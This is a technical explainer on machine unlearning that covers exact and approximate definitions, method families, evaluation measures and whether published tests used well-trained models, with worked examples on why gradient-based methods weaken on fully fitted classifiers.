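# Testing machine unlearning on well-trained models

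## What is machine unlearning, and how is a method tested?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained machine-learning model, using less computation than retraining the model without them. A method that works on a lightly trained network may fail on one trained as thoroughly as a deployed model. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a benchmark covering 23 methods, raised this concern about the networks used in several methods' original papers.

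The demand for unlearning comes largely from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people ask a company to erase their personal data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) argues that the erasure has to extend to any model trained on the data, since the model may have memorised it. Other requests concern bad data, such as mislabelled images or examples that an attacker planted to corrupt the model's behaviour. Retraining without the unwanted examples solves all of these cases, but it is expensive, because the company would have to pay for a new training run at every request. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than 100 million dollars for training the language model GPT-4.

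### The definition

Let $D$ be the training set and $A$ the training procedure. The *original model* $\theta_o = A(D)$ is trained on all the data. The *forget set* $D_f$ contains the examples to remove, and the *retain set* $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ contains the rest. The *retrained model* $\theta_r = A(D_r)$ is trained from scratch on the retain set alone and is the usual standard for judging unlearning. An unlearning method $U$ starts from the original model and produces the *unlearned model* $\theta_u = U(\theta_o, D_f, D)$, which should be as close as possible to the retrained model.

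Closeness here is a relation between probability distributions. Training starts from random weights and runs through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data end with different weights, and a comparison of one unlearned model with one retrained model can mislead. *Exact unlearning* therefore requires that, for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\theta_u \in R] = \Pr[\theta_r \in R].$$

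In words, unlearning must produce each possible model exactly as often as retraining would. A looser standard, which borrows its form from the privacy theory known as differential privacy, allows a small discrepancy. A method achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every $R$,

$$\Pr[\theta_r \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\theta_u \in R] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\theta_u \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\theta_r \in R] + \delta.$$

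The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much more likely any outcome can be under one procedure than under the other, and $\delta$ allows small exceptions to that limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, any outcome is at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. If unlearning and retraining are equally likely beforehand, someone guessing which one produced a given model will then be wrong at least 47.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Exact unlearning is the case where both numbers are zero.

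According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), the report on a competition held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the only known way to achieve exact unlearning in deep networks is to retrain all or part of the model. Nearly all other methods are *approximate unlearning*. They use little compute to change the original model's weights so that it resembles the retrained model, but they don't guarantee that it does. The values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for these methods are generally unknown, so the field relies heavily on experiments.

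A *fully fitted* or *interpolating* model classifies all its training data correctly, with a loss (the error that training minimises) near zero. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) observe in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that such a model may therefore have a low loss on the retain set before unlearning begins. For these models, a definition of unlearning must require more than a low loss on the retain set.

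Nor does successful unlearning mean that the model gets the forgotten examples wrong. A network that has never seen a particular photograph of a cat will usually still recognise the cat, because it has learned from other cats. What has to go is the extra effect of having trained on that photograph. The *memorisation score*, due to Vitaly Feldman, measures this effect for an example $x_i$ with label $y_i$:

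$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{\theta \sim A(D)}[\theta(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{\theta \sim A(D \setminus \{i\})}[\theta(x_i) = y_i].$$

The score is how much training on an example raises the probability that a model predicts the example's label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong. An ordinary photo of a cat scores near zero, while one mislabelled as a chair scores near one, because a model is unlikely to answer "chair" unless it trained on that photo.

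Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) conclude in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the right action is to leave the model unchanged if the forget set holds only examples with very low scores.

The same paper proposes reserving "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, based on a few examples of it. Many recent papers, especially on language models, already use the word this way. The paper would call the removal of specific examples' influence "untraining". *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) instead proposes that "machine unlearning" should mean matching a retrained model, and that work that makes a model refuse or suppress certain answers should go under other names. Both papers accept that the two goals differ and need different tests. A model that refuses to answer can satisfy a safety policy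 even though the training data still influences it. From here on, "unlearning" has its older meaning, with the retrained model as the standard, unless the text says otherwise.

### Families of methods

*Fine-tuning* continues training the original model for a few passes over the retain set only. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from earlier data when trained on other data.

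*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by changing the weights in steps that raise the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) traces the approach to a 2020 method called NegGrad and proves that a single step of the right size succeeds in some simple models. The plain version does not protect the rest of what the model has learned, so a later variant, Negative Gradient Plus, lowers the loss on the retain set at the same time.

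*Influence-function updates* estimate in one calculation how the weights would have differed without the forget set. In its basic form the update is

$$\theta_u \approx \theta_o + H^{-1} \sum_{z \in D_f} \nabla \ell(z, \theta_o),$$

where $\nabla \ell(z, \theta_o)$ is the gradient of the loss on example $z$ (the direction in weight space that raises it fastest) and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. For a large network $H$ is far too big to invert, so practical versions approximate it.

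*Random relabelling* randomly assigns wrong labels to the forget set and briefly trains the model on them, as *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes. *Teacher–student methods* train a copy of the original model to imitate a teacher network's outputs on the retain set but not on the forget set. In one version, SCRUB, the copy stays close to the original model on the retain set and moves away from it on the forget set. In another, Bad Teacher, the copy imitates an untrained network on the forget set.

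*Fisher-based methods* use the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's outputs on some data depend on each weight. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, added random noise to the weights, concentrating it where it would least harm performance on the retained data. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, introduced a method that finds the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data at large and shrinks them in proportion, with no further training. The method is called Selective Synaptic Dampening.

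Unlike the other families, *sharded retraining* is exact. In the SISA scheme of Bourtoule and colleagues, the developer splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose shard held the example. Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because each model learns from less of it. On a simple task based on shopping records, SISA handled eight requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lost less than two percentage points. On the large image collection ImageNet, it was only 1.36 times faster, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from pre-trained networks greatly reduced this loss. SISA also has to be in place before training begins, so developers cannot apply it to an existing model.

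### The standard test

A tester trains the original model on the full dataset and then picks a forget set. In *random-sample forgetting*, the forget set is random examples from across the classes, and in *class forgetting* it is every example of one class. The tester applies the unlearning method to the original model, trains the retrained model from scratch on the retain set, and compares the two resulting models. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026), for example, removes either one class or a random 5% or 10% of the samples and gives the retrained model the same architecture and training settings as the original. Careful studies repeat the whole procedure. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods using ten random starting points per dataset and searched 300 combinations of settings for each method.

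The retrained model used as the reference follows the same training recipe as the original, so if the original is trained only briefly, the reference is too. The procedure doesn't specify how long training should last.

Most of the usual measures are accuracies. Retain accuracy and forget accuracy are the shares of the retain set and forget set that the unlearned model classifies correctly, and test accuracy is the same share for images outside the training data. The *generalisation gap* is accuracy on training data minus accuracy on unseen data. The informative number for forget accuracy is the *forget-accuracy gap*, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set minus the retrained model's, in percentage points. Zero is ideal. A positive gap suggests that some of the forget set's influence remains, while a negative gap means that the method has reduced accuracy on the forget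 set more than retraining would have. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn against treating a more extreme score as better, both for forget accuracy and for the other measures.

A *membership inference attack* tests, from a model's outputs, whether an example was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident on examples they have trained on, which the attack exploits. In a common version, the tester trains a small classifier to distinguish the model's outputs on retained examples from its outputs on test examples, then runs the classifier on the forget set. The score is the share of the forget set that the classifier labels "unseen". *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes the success rate of such attacks as a widely used measure of privacy in unlearning, though Hayes and colleagues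 found that the attacks common in this literature overstate how well unlearning protects privacy.

The last measure is running time, since a method slower than retraining has no purpose. Jia and colleagues timed four methods on a common network, ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Gradient ascent took 2% of the retraining time, fine-tuning 6% and an influence-function update 8%, but Golatkar's Fisher method took 90%. The NeurIPS competition enforced a cut-off at roughly 20% of the retraining time.

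### An example with numbers

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital has trained a classifier on 10,000 images in ten equal classes, and the model is fully fitted. Patients then ask the hospital to delete 500 of the images, which are spread across the classes. The hospital tries three unlearning methods, A, B and C, and also retrains the model from scratch for comparison.

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Forget-accuracy gap | Test accuracy | Forget set labelled "unseen" | Time |
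|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100% | 90% | 0 | 90% | 20% | 100 min |
| Original, unchanged | 100% | 100% | +10 | 90% | 2% | 0 min |
| Method A | 100% | 99% | +9 | 90% | 3% | 6 min |
| Method B | 85% | 60% | −30 | 76% | 45% | 2 min |
| Method C | 99% | 91% | +1 | 89% | 19% | 10 min |

The retrained model classifies 450 of the 500 deleted images correctly. It was not trained on them, so its accuracy on them matches its test accuracy.

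The second row is the *do-nothing baseline*, which is the original model submitted unchanged as the unlearned model. Its forget-accuracy gap of 10 points equals its generalisation gap, as expected when the forget set is a random sample and retraining barely changes test accuracy. Method A keeps its accuracy and runs fast, but it hardly differs from this baseline. It would still rank best of the three on retain and test accuracy alone.

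Although Method B has the lowest forget accuracy and the highest "unseen" score, it is the worst result in the table because it has damaged the classifier for everybody. The classifier also makes far more errors on the deleted images than a retrained one would. Golatkar and colleagues use the term "Streisand effect" for crude forgetting that makes the deleted examples more conspicuous than before.

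Method C comes closest to retraining and takes a tenth of the time, but the table does not prove that it has unlearned the images. Its 45 errors on the forget set may be on different images from the retrained model's 50, and an average would not show this. The competition report by Triantafillou and colleagues therefore compares the distributions of outputs for each image, over many trained models.

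If the hospital instead had to delete all 1,000 images of one class, the retrained model would be trained without examples of that class and would never predict it. The reference forget accuracy would then be 0%, and the do-nothing baseline would have a gap of +100 points instead of +10.

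## What counts as a well-trained model, and how well trained were the models in published tests?

The complaint about poorly trained models comes from an appendix in which Li and colleagues try to explain why three gradient-based methods performed badly. The methods, Unrolling, First-order and Second-order, removed little of the forget set's influence in most tests on a network trained on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the network fitted its training data so closely that its gradients shrank almost to zero and became too small for the methods to use. They also state as fact, without giving figures, that the original papers used models that were "not well-trained".

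"Well trained" can mean at least five things:

- *Convergence* means that training has settled. The gradient of the training loss is close to zero, and further steps no longer lower the loss.
- *Fit* is the model's accuracy on its own training data. Fully fitted models are the extreme case.
- *Generalisation* is accuracy on unseen data, judged against what the same architecture normally reaches on the same dataset.
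- *Data* covers how many examples the model learned from and how varied they were.
- *Repetition* is how often the model saw each example. In most experiments this is the number of *epochs*, or full passes through the training data, multiplied by the number of copies of the example.

A model can converge without fitting its data. Suppose that the training data for a spam filter contains the same email twice, labelled once as spam and once as harmless. A logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, gives both copies the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong however long it trains. It still converges. With the usual penalty on large weights, training ends at the point where

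$$\sum_i \nabla \ell(z_i, \theta) + \lambda\theta = 0,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The total is zero, but the gradients of the two emails are not. They push the weights in opposite directions.

A perfect fit to the training data also doesn't guarantee high test accuracy. The TinyImageNet network of Li and colleagues classifies all its training images correctly but only 59.88% of its test images. Their CIFAR-10 network also scores 100% on its training data, but reaches 93.24% on test images. The two networks were trained with the same recipe, but they differ in architecture and in the amount of training data, with 5,000 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 500 for TinyImageNet. Li and colleagues also split CIFAR-10 into five shards for the SISA scheme. The five resulting networks reached 83.82% by vote, more than nine points below the single network trained on all the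 data.

The number of epochs is a poor guide to how well trained a model is. In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) trained DistilBERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It reached its peak accuracy, about 92%, after three epochs. In the same paper, an image network trained from random weights scored 77% on CIFAR-10 after fifty epochs.

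### What the original papers used

The Unrolling method comes from *Unrolling SGD*. It estimates an example's effect on the weights from a single gradient and adds that gradient back. The other two methods that Li and colleagues criticise, the First-order and Second-order updates, come from *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021). Both replace the unwanted data with a corrected version. The First-order update moves the weights by the difference between the gradients of the two versions, and the Second-order update is a form of influence-function update.

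*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) proposed a fourth method, Amnesiac unlearning, in which the developer logs the weight changes from each training batch (the small group of examples used in one training step). To delete an example, the developer subtracts the changes from every batch that contained it.

The table shows how the models in these papers were trained, with two later papers for comparison. A dash means the description of the experiment gives no figure.

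| Experiment | Training data | Model | Epochs | Augmentation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thudi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | ResNet-18 | 10–50 | none | – | 76–77% |
| Thudi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | VGG-19 | 10–50 | none | – | 78–82% |
| Thudi and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 50,000 images | ResNet-18 | 10–50 | none | – | 44–46% |
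| Thudi and colleagues | IMDb, 25,000 film reviews | DistilBERT, pre-trained | 3 | – | – | 92% |
| Warnecke and colleagues | Four datasets, about 600 to 39,000 examples | Logistic regression | – | – | – | in charts only |
| Warnecke and colleagues | The novel *Alice in Wonderland* | Recurrent network, 3.3 million weights | – | – | – | in charts only |
| Warnecke and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | Small convolutional network, 1.8 million weights | – | – | – | 87% |
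| Graves and colleagues | MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | ResNet-18 | – | – | – | in charts only |
| Graves and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 50,000 images | ResNet-18 | 10 | – | – | in charts only |
| Fisher forgetting, as set up by Li and colleagues | Small subset of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 at 40% size, pre-trained on CIFAR-100 | 200 for pre-training | crops and flips | 100% | 81.2% |
| Hayes and colleagues | Half of CIFAR-10, 25,000 images | ResNet-18 | over 80 | none | – | 73% |
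| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | ResNet-18 | 200 | crops and flips | 100% | 93.24% |
| Li and colleagues | 50 classes of TinyImageNet, 25,000 images | MobileViT | 200 | crops and flips | 100% | 59.88% |

Judged by test accuracy, the charge is right about the image models of Thudi and colleagues. They started from a public implementation that reaches 93% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They removed the schedule that changes the step size during training, and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, because their derivation assumes a constant step size and plain gradient descent. They also removed *data augmentation*, which shows the network altered versions of each image, such as shifted or mirrored ones, because it would put several versions of the deleted image into the training data.

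The resulting network's test accuracy was about 16 points below the standard. More training did not help, since accuracy was 77.1% after 10 epochs and 76.9% after 50. The low accuracy therefore came from the training recipe, not from stopping early. In one run, a strong penalty on large weights was by itself enough to raise a 40-epoch network's accuracy from 76.9% to 81.3%.

This criticism does not apply to the DistilBERT experiment in the same paper, because that model had stopped improving on its task and classified unseen reviews well.

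Another problem with these tests is that most of the reference models had already trained many times on the batch they were supposed to leave out. To build them, Thudi and colleagues took a network that had trained on the full dataset for 10 to 80 epochs and continued its training without that batch. A comparison with such a reference can only show what the batch contributed in the last stretch of training, which is much less than the method would have to remove to satisfy a deletion request.

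This criticism applies less to Warnecke and colleagues. Their models are simple logistic regressions for spam, malware, diabetes and income data, but the loss has a single lowest point, and their proofs assume that training has reached it.

Their recurrent network had also memorised the data that the method was supposed to remove, whatever its accuracy on the rest of the text. Warnecke and colleagues planted a sentence with an invented telephone number in the text of *Alice in Wonderland* and repeated it many times. After training, the number was the network's most likely completion of the sentence. They measured memorisation by exposure, a score that rises as a model ranks the planted number higher among all possible sequences of the same length. The average score was between 43 and 109 before unlearning, depending on the length of the number, and both unlearning updates brought it below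 0.001. One epoch of ordinary fine-tuning left it between 31 and 57.

The CIFAR-10 network is harder to judge. Its 87% accuracy is about six points below the ResNet-18 standard, but the network is much smaller, and 87% may be close to the best it can do. The description gives the optimiser and the step size but not the number of epochs. One epoch of fine-tuning took about 10 seconds and full retraining took over 15 minutes, so if both ran at the same speed, the network trained for roughly 90 epochs, which is not a short run for a network of this size.

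The task in that experiment also differed from most of those in *MUBox*. Warnecke and colleagues had swapped the labels of some training images, such as cats and trucks, and used the updates to restore the right ones. Li and colleagues mostly used the same updates to remove images whose labels were already correct. The updates' failures in *MUBox* could come from the change of task as well as from the better-trained network.

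For their membership inference test on CIFAR-100, Graves and colleagues trained the target network and 16 comparison networks for only 10 epochs each. A similar network that Thudi and colleagues trained without augmentation had 44% test accuracy after 10 epochs. Before unlearning, the attack classified 97.5% of the forget set as training data, which might mean that the network had already memorised it. But Graves and colleagues report only the share of training examples that the attack correctly identified, not how often it wrongly flagged unseen ones, and an attack that flagged nearly everything would score just as well.

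Short training also makes this method more practical, because the log of updates grows with every step. Li and colleagues needed 428 gigabytes to store the updates from 50 epochs, and they say they stopped there because storage was limited. At that rate, the 200 epochs they used for most other methods would have taken about 1.7 terabytes.

According to Li and colleagues, the Fisher method of Golatkar and colleagues assumes a network that has been pre-trained on other data and then fine-tuned, so they pre-trained theirs on CIFAR-100. Following a later paper by Golatkar and colleagues, they also shrank the network and used only a small dataset. The resulting network classifies its training data perfectly and scores 81.2% on test images, so it fits the data well but falls short on dataset size and generalisation. Hayes and colleagues report that the original experiments on SCRUB, the teacher–student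 method, did not use data augmentation.

### The missing figure

Li and colleagues' hypothesis depends on how well a model fits its training data, because gradients on that data shrink when the model classifies it correctly and confidently, regardless of how it performs on test images. The training accuracy column is empty for all three original papers, and test accuracy is not a substitute.

Test accuracy may even be misleading. A network trained without augmentation gets exactly the same images in every epoch, which makes them easier to memorise. Thudi and colleagues' ResNet-18, whose test accuracy stayed flat from the 10th epoch to the 50th, may well have fitted its training data completely. If it did, its generalisation gap was about 23 points, compared with about 7 for the CIFAR-10 network in *MUBox*. Judged by test accuracy, such a network would be badly trained, but it would fit its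 training data as thoroughly as any other, and its gradients would be just as small.

The charge of undertraining therefore holds for Thudi and colleagues' image models, judged by their test accuracy, and a similar charge would hold for the short training in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*. It does not hold for the tests that used the memorised telephone number or the film reviews. The hypothesis depends on the original models not having fitted their data yet, and that remains unproven.

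Someone could settle the matter by rerunning the experiments, because Li and colleagues list public code for all of these methods. Of all 49 papers on unlearning in image classifiers that they reviewed, though, 30.6% had experiments but no public code, and half of the code releases came with only partial instructions.

### How a weak recipe becomes the standard

Hayes and colleagues, who are strong critics of weak evaluation, trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained each network for over 80 epochs because accuracy on held-out images was still rising, and they lowered the step size every 30 epochs. The networks averaged 73% accuracy on the test set, the lowest CIFAR-10 result in the table.

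Hayes and colleagues give two causes for the low figure. One is that each network trained on only half the dataset. Their membership inference attack works on each image separately, so it needs many networks that trained on the image and many that did not. Training each network on a random half provides about 128 of each for every image. They then ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets per network, which made 10,240 unlearned models per method.

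The other cause is that they trained without augmentation, to stay consistent with two earlier unlearning papers, one of which introduced SCRUB.

Hayes and colleagues probably lost more accuracy by following precedent in their training recipe than by halving the data, as their experiment required. A ResNet-18 reaches about 93% with the full recipe and all the data. Thudi and colleagues kept all the data but dropped augmentation, the schedule and momentum, and got 77%. Hayes and colleagues also dropped augmentation, used half the data, and got 73%. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that halving the data lowered accuracy by a few points and the stripped-down recipe lowered it by many more. The SISA result in *MUBox* supports this. Those five networks each learned from only 10,000 images, under a benchmark recipe with augmentation. Together they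 still beat the ResNet-18 that Thudi and colleagues trained on all 50,000, although voting accounts for part of the lead.

Researchers keep copying such a set-up because a new paper has to compare its method or test with older methods, whose settings were chosen for a particular kind of network. If the new paper trains its networks differently and an old method does badly, nobody can tell whether the method failed or merely needed new settings. Copying the old network avoids this problem, but it also gives the next paper one more precedent to match. Each decision is reasonable, but together they produce evidence about networks that few people would deploy.

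The networks of Hayes and colleagues had low test accuracy, but they seem to have fitted their training images much more closely than unseen ones. Before any unlearning, attacks could tell the two apart more than 78% of the time. Here too, "poorly trained" is a better description of the networks' generalisation than of their fit to the training data.

### Current set-ups

Li and colleagues did not follow this convention. They trained for 200 epochs with momentum, a step size that decreased gradually throughout training, and random crops and flips. Their accuracy of 93.24% matches the 93% of the public implementation that Thudi and colleagues had started from, so it is ordinary for this architecture.

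Other recent papers use shorter training, such as the 50 epochs on CIFAR in Naderloui and colleagues (2025). A model trained for 50 epochs isn't necessarily poorly trained. Thudi and colleagues' stripped-down ResNet-18 reached 77% after 50 epochs and their VGG-19 reached 81%, but augmentation and a good schedule would probably have brought accuracy much closer to 93% in the same number of epochs. Readers need the recipe and the training and test accuracies to judge how well trained a paper's models were.

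Even within *MUBox*, the networks differ. Li and colleagues tested Amnesiac unlearning on a network trained for 50 epochs, and three other methods on a ResNet-18 at 40% of its normal size. Two of those three also started from pre-trained weights and used smaller datasets. The paper discloses these exceptions and attributes them to the methods' assumptions and to limited computing resources. But it reports these scores in the same tables as the rest, so a low score for one of these four methods may partly reflect the network used to test it.

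## Why might an unlearning method stop working once the model fits its training data?

The hypothesis of Li and colleagues depends on how classifiers learn. A classifier with $K$ classes turns an image into $K$ scores, called *logits*, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Training usually minimises the *cross-entropy loss* $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the image's label. Substituting the softmax gives

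$$\ell = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$. The first term contributes $-1$ for the labelled class and nothing for the others. In vector form,

$$\nabla_z \ell = p - e_y,$$

where $e_y$ is the *one-hot label*, with a 1 in position $y$ and 0 everywhere else. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore the model's error, class by class. To get the gradient for the weights, the chain rule multiplies this error by the matrix $J$, which records how each logit changes with each weight:

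$$\nabla_\theta \ell = J^\top (p - e_y).$$

Suppose there are ten classes and the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.70, the error is $-0.30$ for that class and $0.033$ for each of the others, and the vector has length 0.32. At a probability of 0.9999, its length is about 0.0001, or 3,000 times smaller. $J$ also differs between the two models, but it would have to be 3,000 times larger in the fitted model to make up for this.

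Perfect training accuracy doesn't guarantee such small gradients. A model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 classifies the image correctly, but its error on that class is still 0.49. Li and colleagues infer that the gradients are small from how well their network was trained. That inference is reasonable after 200 epochs, but they didn't measure the gradients.

Unlearning methods differ in what they compare the model's output with, and some comparisons give a large error even on a fitted model. The table shows the same calculation for four methods.

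| The method compares the output with | Example | Length of error at 0.70 | Length of error at 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true label | Gradient ascent, fine-tuning | 0.32 | 0.0001 |
| A random wrong label | Random relabelling | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| An untrained network's output (0.1 for every class) | Bad Teacher | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| The original model's output | SCRUB, at its first step | 0 | 0 |

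### Methods that use the true labels

When a method takes a single gradient step on the forget set, its update shrinks by the same factor as the gradient. A step size that removes the right amount of influence from a lightly trained network will change a fitted network's weights about 3,000 times less.

The First-order update may have worked on the memorised telephone number because it had a corrected version of the text to learn from. A model that has memorised the wrong version gives the corrected one a low probability, so the gradient for the correction is large. Deleting a correctly labelled image involves no correction, so the update has only the gradient for that image, which is tiny because the model already fits it.

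Fine-tuning on the retain set has the same problem. A fitted model's retain loss is already near zero, so minimizing it further barely changes the weights. Jia and colleagues add a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes every non-zero weight toward zero equally hard, however well the model fits. The penalty doesn't use the forget set, so it can cause forgetting only because the retain loss counteracts changes that would worsen predictions on the retain set, while no term does the same for the forget set.

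Repeated gradient ascent can escape the small gradients of a well-fitted model, because each step lowers the model's confidence and so makes the next gradient larger. Suppose a model with one weight $w$ gives an example's correct class the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. With a step size of 1, each ascent step lowers $w$ by $1-p$. Starting from 0.9999, $p$ takes about 9,900 steps to fall to 0.99, another 100 to fall to 0.70, and only three more to fall below 0.5, so it barely changes for about 99% of the run.

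A larger step size shortens the wait. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* shows that one large step can be enough, even for a model that has trained for a very long time. The proof covers linear classifiers and two-layer networks that separate two classes, labelled $y_i = \pm 1$. As training continues, the weights of such a model settle into a direction in which they are approximately a weighted sum over the training examples:

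$$\theta \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i \nabla_\theta N(x_i, \theta), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where $N$ is the model's output. An ascent step on one example subtracts a multiple of that example's own term. The small loss gradient makes the multiple small, but a large enough step size cancels the term. The result is close to a solution for the remaining examples, provided that the inputs have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles to each other. Cancelling one term then hardly disturbs the rest. Photographs of the same kind of object overlap much more than this.

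Choosing the step size is difficult. In the one-weight model, lowering $p$ from 0.9999 to 0.90, a plausible value for a retrained model, in a single step requires a step size of about 70,000. The same step size would drive the probability of an example that starts at 0.99 practically to zero. A real forget set contains images that the model fits to different degrees, and the images with the worst fit contribute most of the total gradient. A step size chosen on a lightly trained network will be far too small for a fitted network, but a much larger step size may wreck the model.

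A tiny gradient still has a direction, so Li and colleagues' phrase "no effective information" is too strong. In the same TinyImageNet network, their First-order update brought accuracy on a removed class to within three points of the retrained model, perhaps because images of one class push the weights in similar directions.

Larger steps do not help if the update moves the model in the wrong direction, and Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that it often does. They ran gradient ascent on small ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with and without descent on the retain set, and compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either left the model almost unchanged or ruined it. A few runs seemed to forget ten random images without damaging the model, but only with the right step size and stopping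 time, which a developer cannot identify without a retrained model for comparison.

The slow start and sudden collapse of the one-weight model would produce this pattern. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues instead blame the similarity between the forget set and the retain set. In their simplest case, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights is trained on identical examples. Retraining without some of them changes nothing, because the average loss stays the same. But if an unlearning method lowers the average loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set, the two effects cancel, and the penalty pulls the weight to zero. The original model was already the correct result, but unlearning erases everything it learned. This failure does not depend on the step size or on how closely the original model fits its data.

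### Methods that supply their own error

Random relabelling doesn't require the model to be wrong about the true label. A fitted model gives the new label almost no probability, so the error is largest when the fit is closest. The Bad Teacher method benefits in the same way. For the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is $p - q$, where $p$ is the model's output and $q$ is the teacher's, and a confident model's output is far from an untrained teacher's.

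SCRUB pushes its copy away from the original model's outputs on the forget set, but at the first step the two networks are identical, so the difference between their outputs, $p - q$, is zero however well they are trained. Something else has to separate them first, possibly the ordinary loss on the retain set, which SCRUB also minimises. This loss moves the copy straight away if the model is lightly trained, but hardly moves it if the model already fits its training data.

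Training on random labels avoids the vanishing gradient, but a large gradient only means that the model will change. A wrong label produces an equally large gradient for a confidently recognised image that was never in the training data, so the gradient's size doesn't measure what the model learned from the image. A model retrained without the forgotten images would still classify most of them correctly, while random labels train the model to get them wrong. These methods may therefore make the model less accurate on those images than a retrained model would be.

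Amnesiac unlearning avoids the problem because its log includes the early updates, made when the gradients were still large. Sharded retraining avoids it too, because the affected model starts again from random weights.

### Methods that divide by curvature or importance

Influence-function updates, including the Second-order update in *MUBox*, divide the forget set's gradient by the curvature of the loss. Curvature can shrink along with the gradient. Suppose that the one-weight model has trained on 100 identical examples. Each contributes a gradient of size $1-p$ and a curvature of $p(1-p)$. To delete one example, the update changes $w$ by

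$$\frac{1-p}{100\,p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{100\,p}.$$

The factor $1-p$ cancels, so the update only shrinks from 0.0143 at $p = 0.70$ to 0.0100 at $p = 0.9999$ and doesn't vanish.

In a large network, though, the loss has almost no curvature in many directions, and dividing by it would produce enormous updates. Implementations usually add a constant $\mu$, called *damping*, to keep the calculation stable:

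$$\frac{1-p}{100\,p(1-p) + \mu}.$$

With $\mu = 1$, the update is 0.0136 at $p = 0.70$, almost the same as before, but only 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$. The gradient and the curvature have both become small, while the damping has stayed the same. A damping setting that has no visible effect on a lightly trained model can therefore reduce the update to almost zero on a fitted one.

Like damping, a penalty on large weights adds a constant to the curvature, but it does less harm if it was part of the original training, because the weights then stop growing before the gradients become tiny. Damping could explain why the Second-order update left the networks in *MUBox* almost unchanged. Rerunning the update with several values of $\mu$ would test this.

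Selective Synaptic Dampening relies on the ratio between a weight's importance to the forget set and its importance to the full training set. It estimates both from squared gradients, so if every gradient becomes 3,000 times smaller, both estimates become nine million times smaller and the ratio stays the same.

In practice, gradients don't all shrink equally. Suppose a forget set has 1,000 images, and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9999 for 999 of them and 0.70 for the other. If $J$ is similar for all of them, squaring the gradients widens the gap so much that the one badly fitted image supplies 99.99% of the total. The method will then select mainly the weights that matter to that image, with little influence from the other 999. Fisher-based ratios may therefore become erratic on a fitted model, whereas a gradient step would just become weak.

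The Fisher method of Golatkar and colleagues could fail by adding too much noise. As Li and colleagues describe it, the noise has a variance equal to the inverse of the Fisher information on the retain set. When the gradients shrink, the Fisher information shrinks too, so the variance grows. Unless the developer rescales or caps the noise, it will be far larger on a fitted model than on a lightly trained one.

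### When the original model already meets the definition

Block and colleagues object to defining unlearning by a low retain loss for models that have more weights than they need. If a model is too small to fit all its data, the retain loss has a single lowest point, and unlearning can be defined as reaching it. A larger model has many lowest points, and the original model is already at one of them, so the do-nothing baseline would count as successful unlearning.

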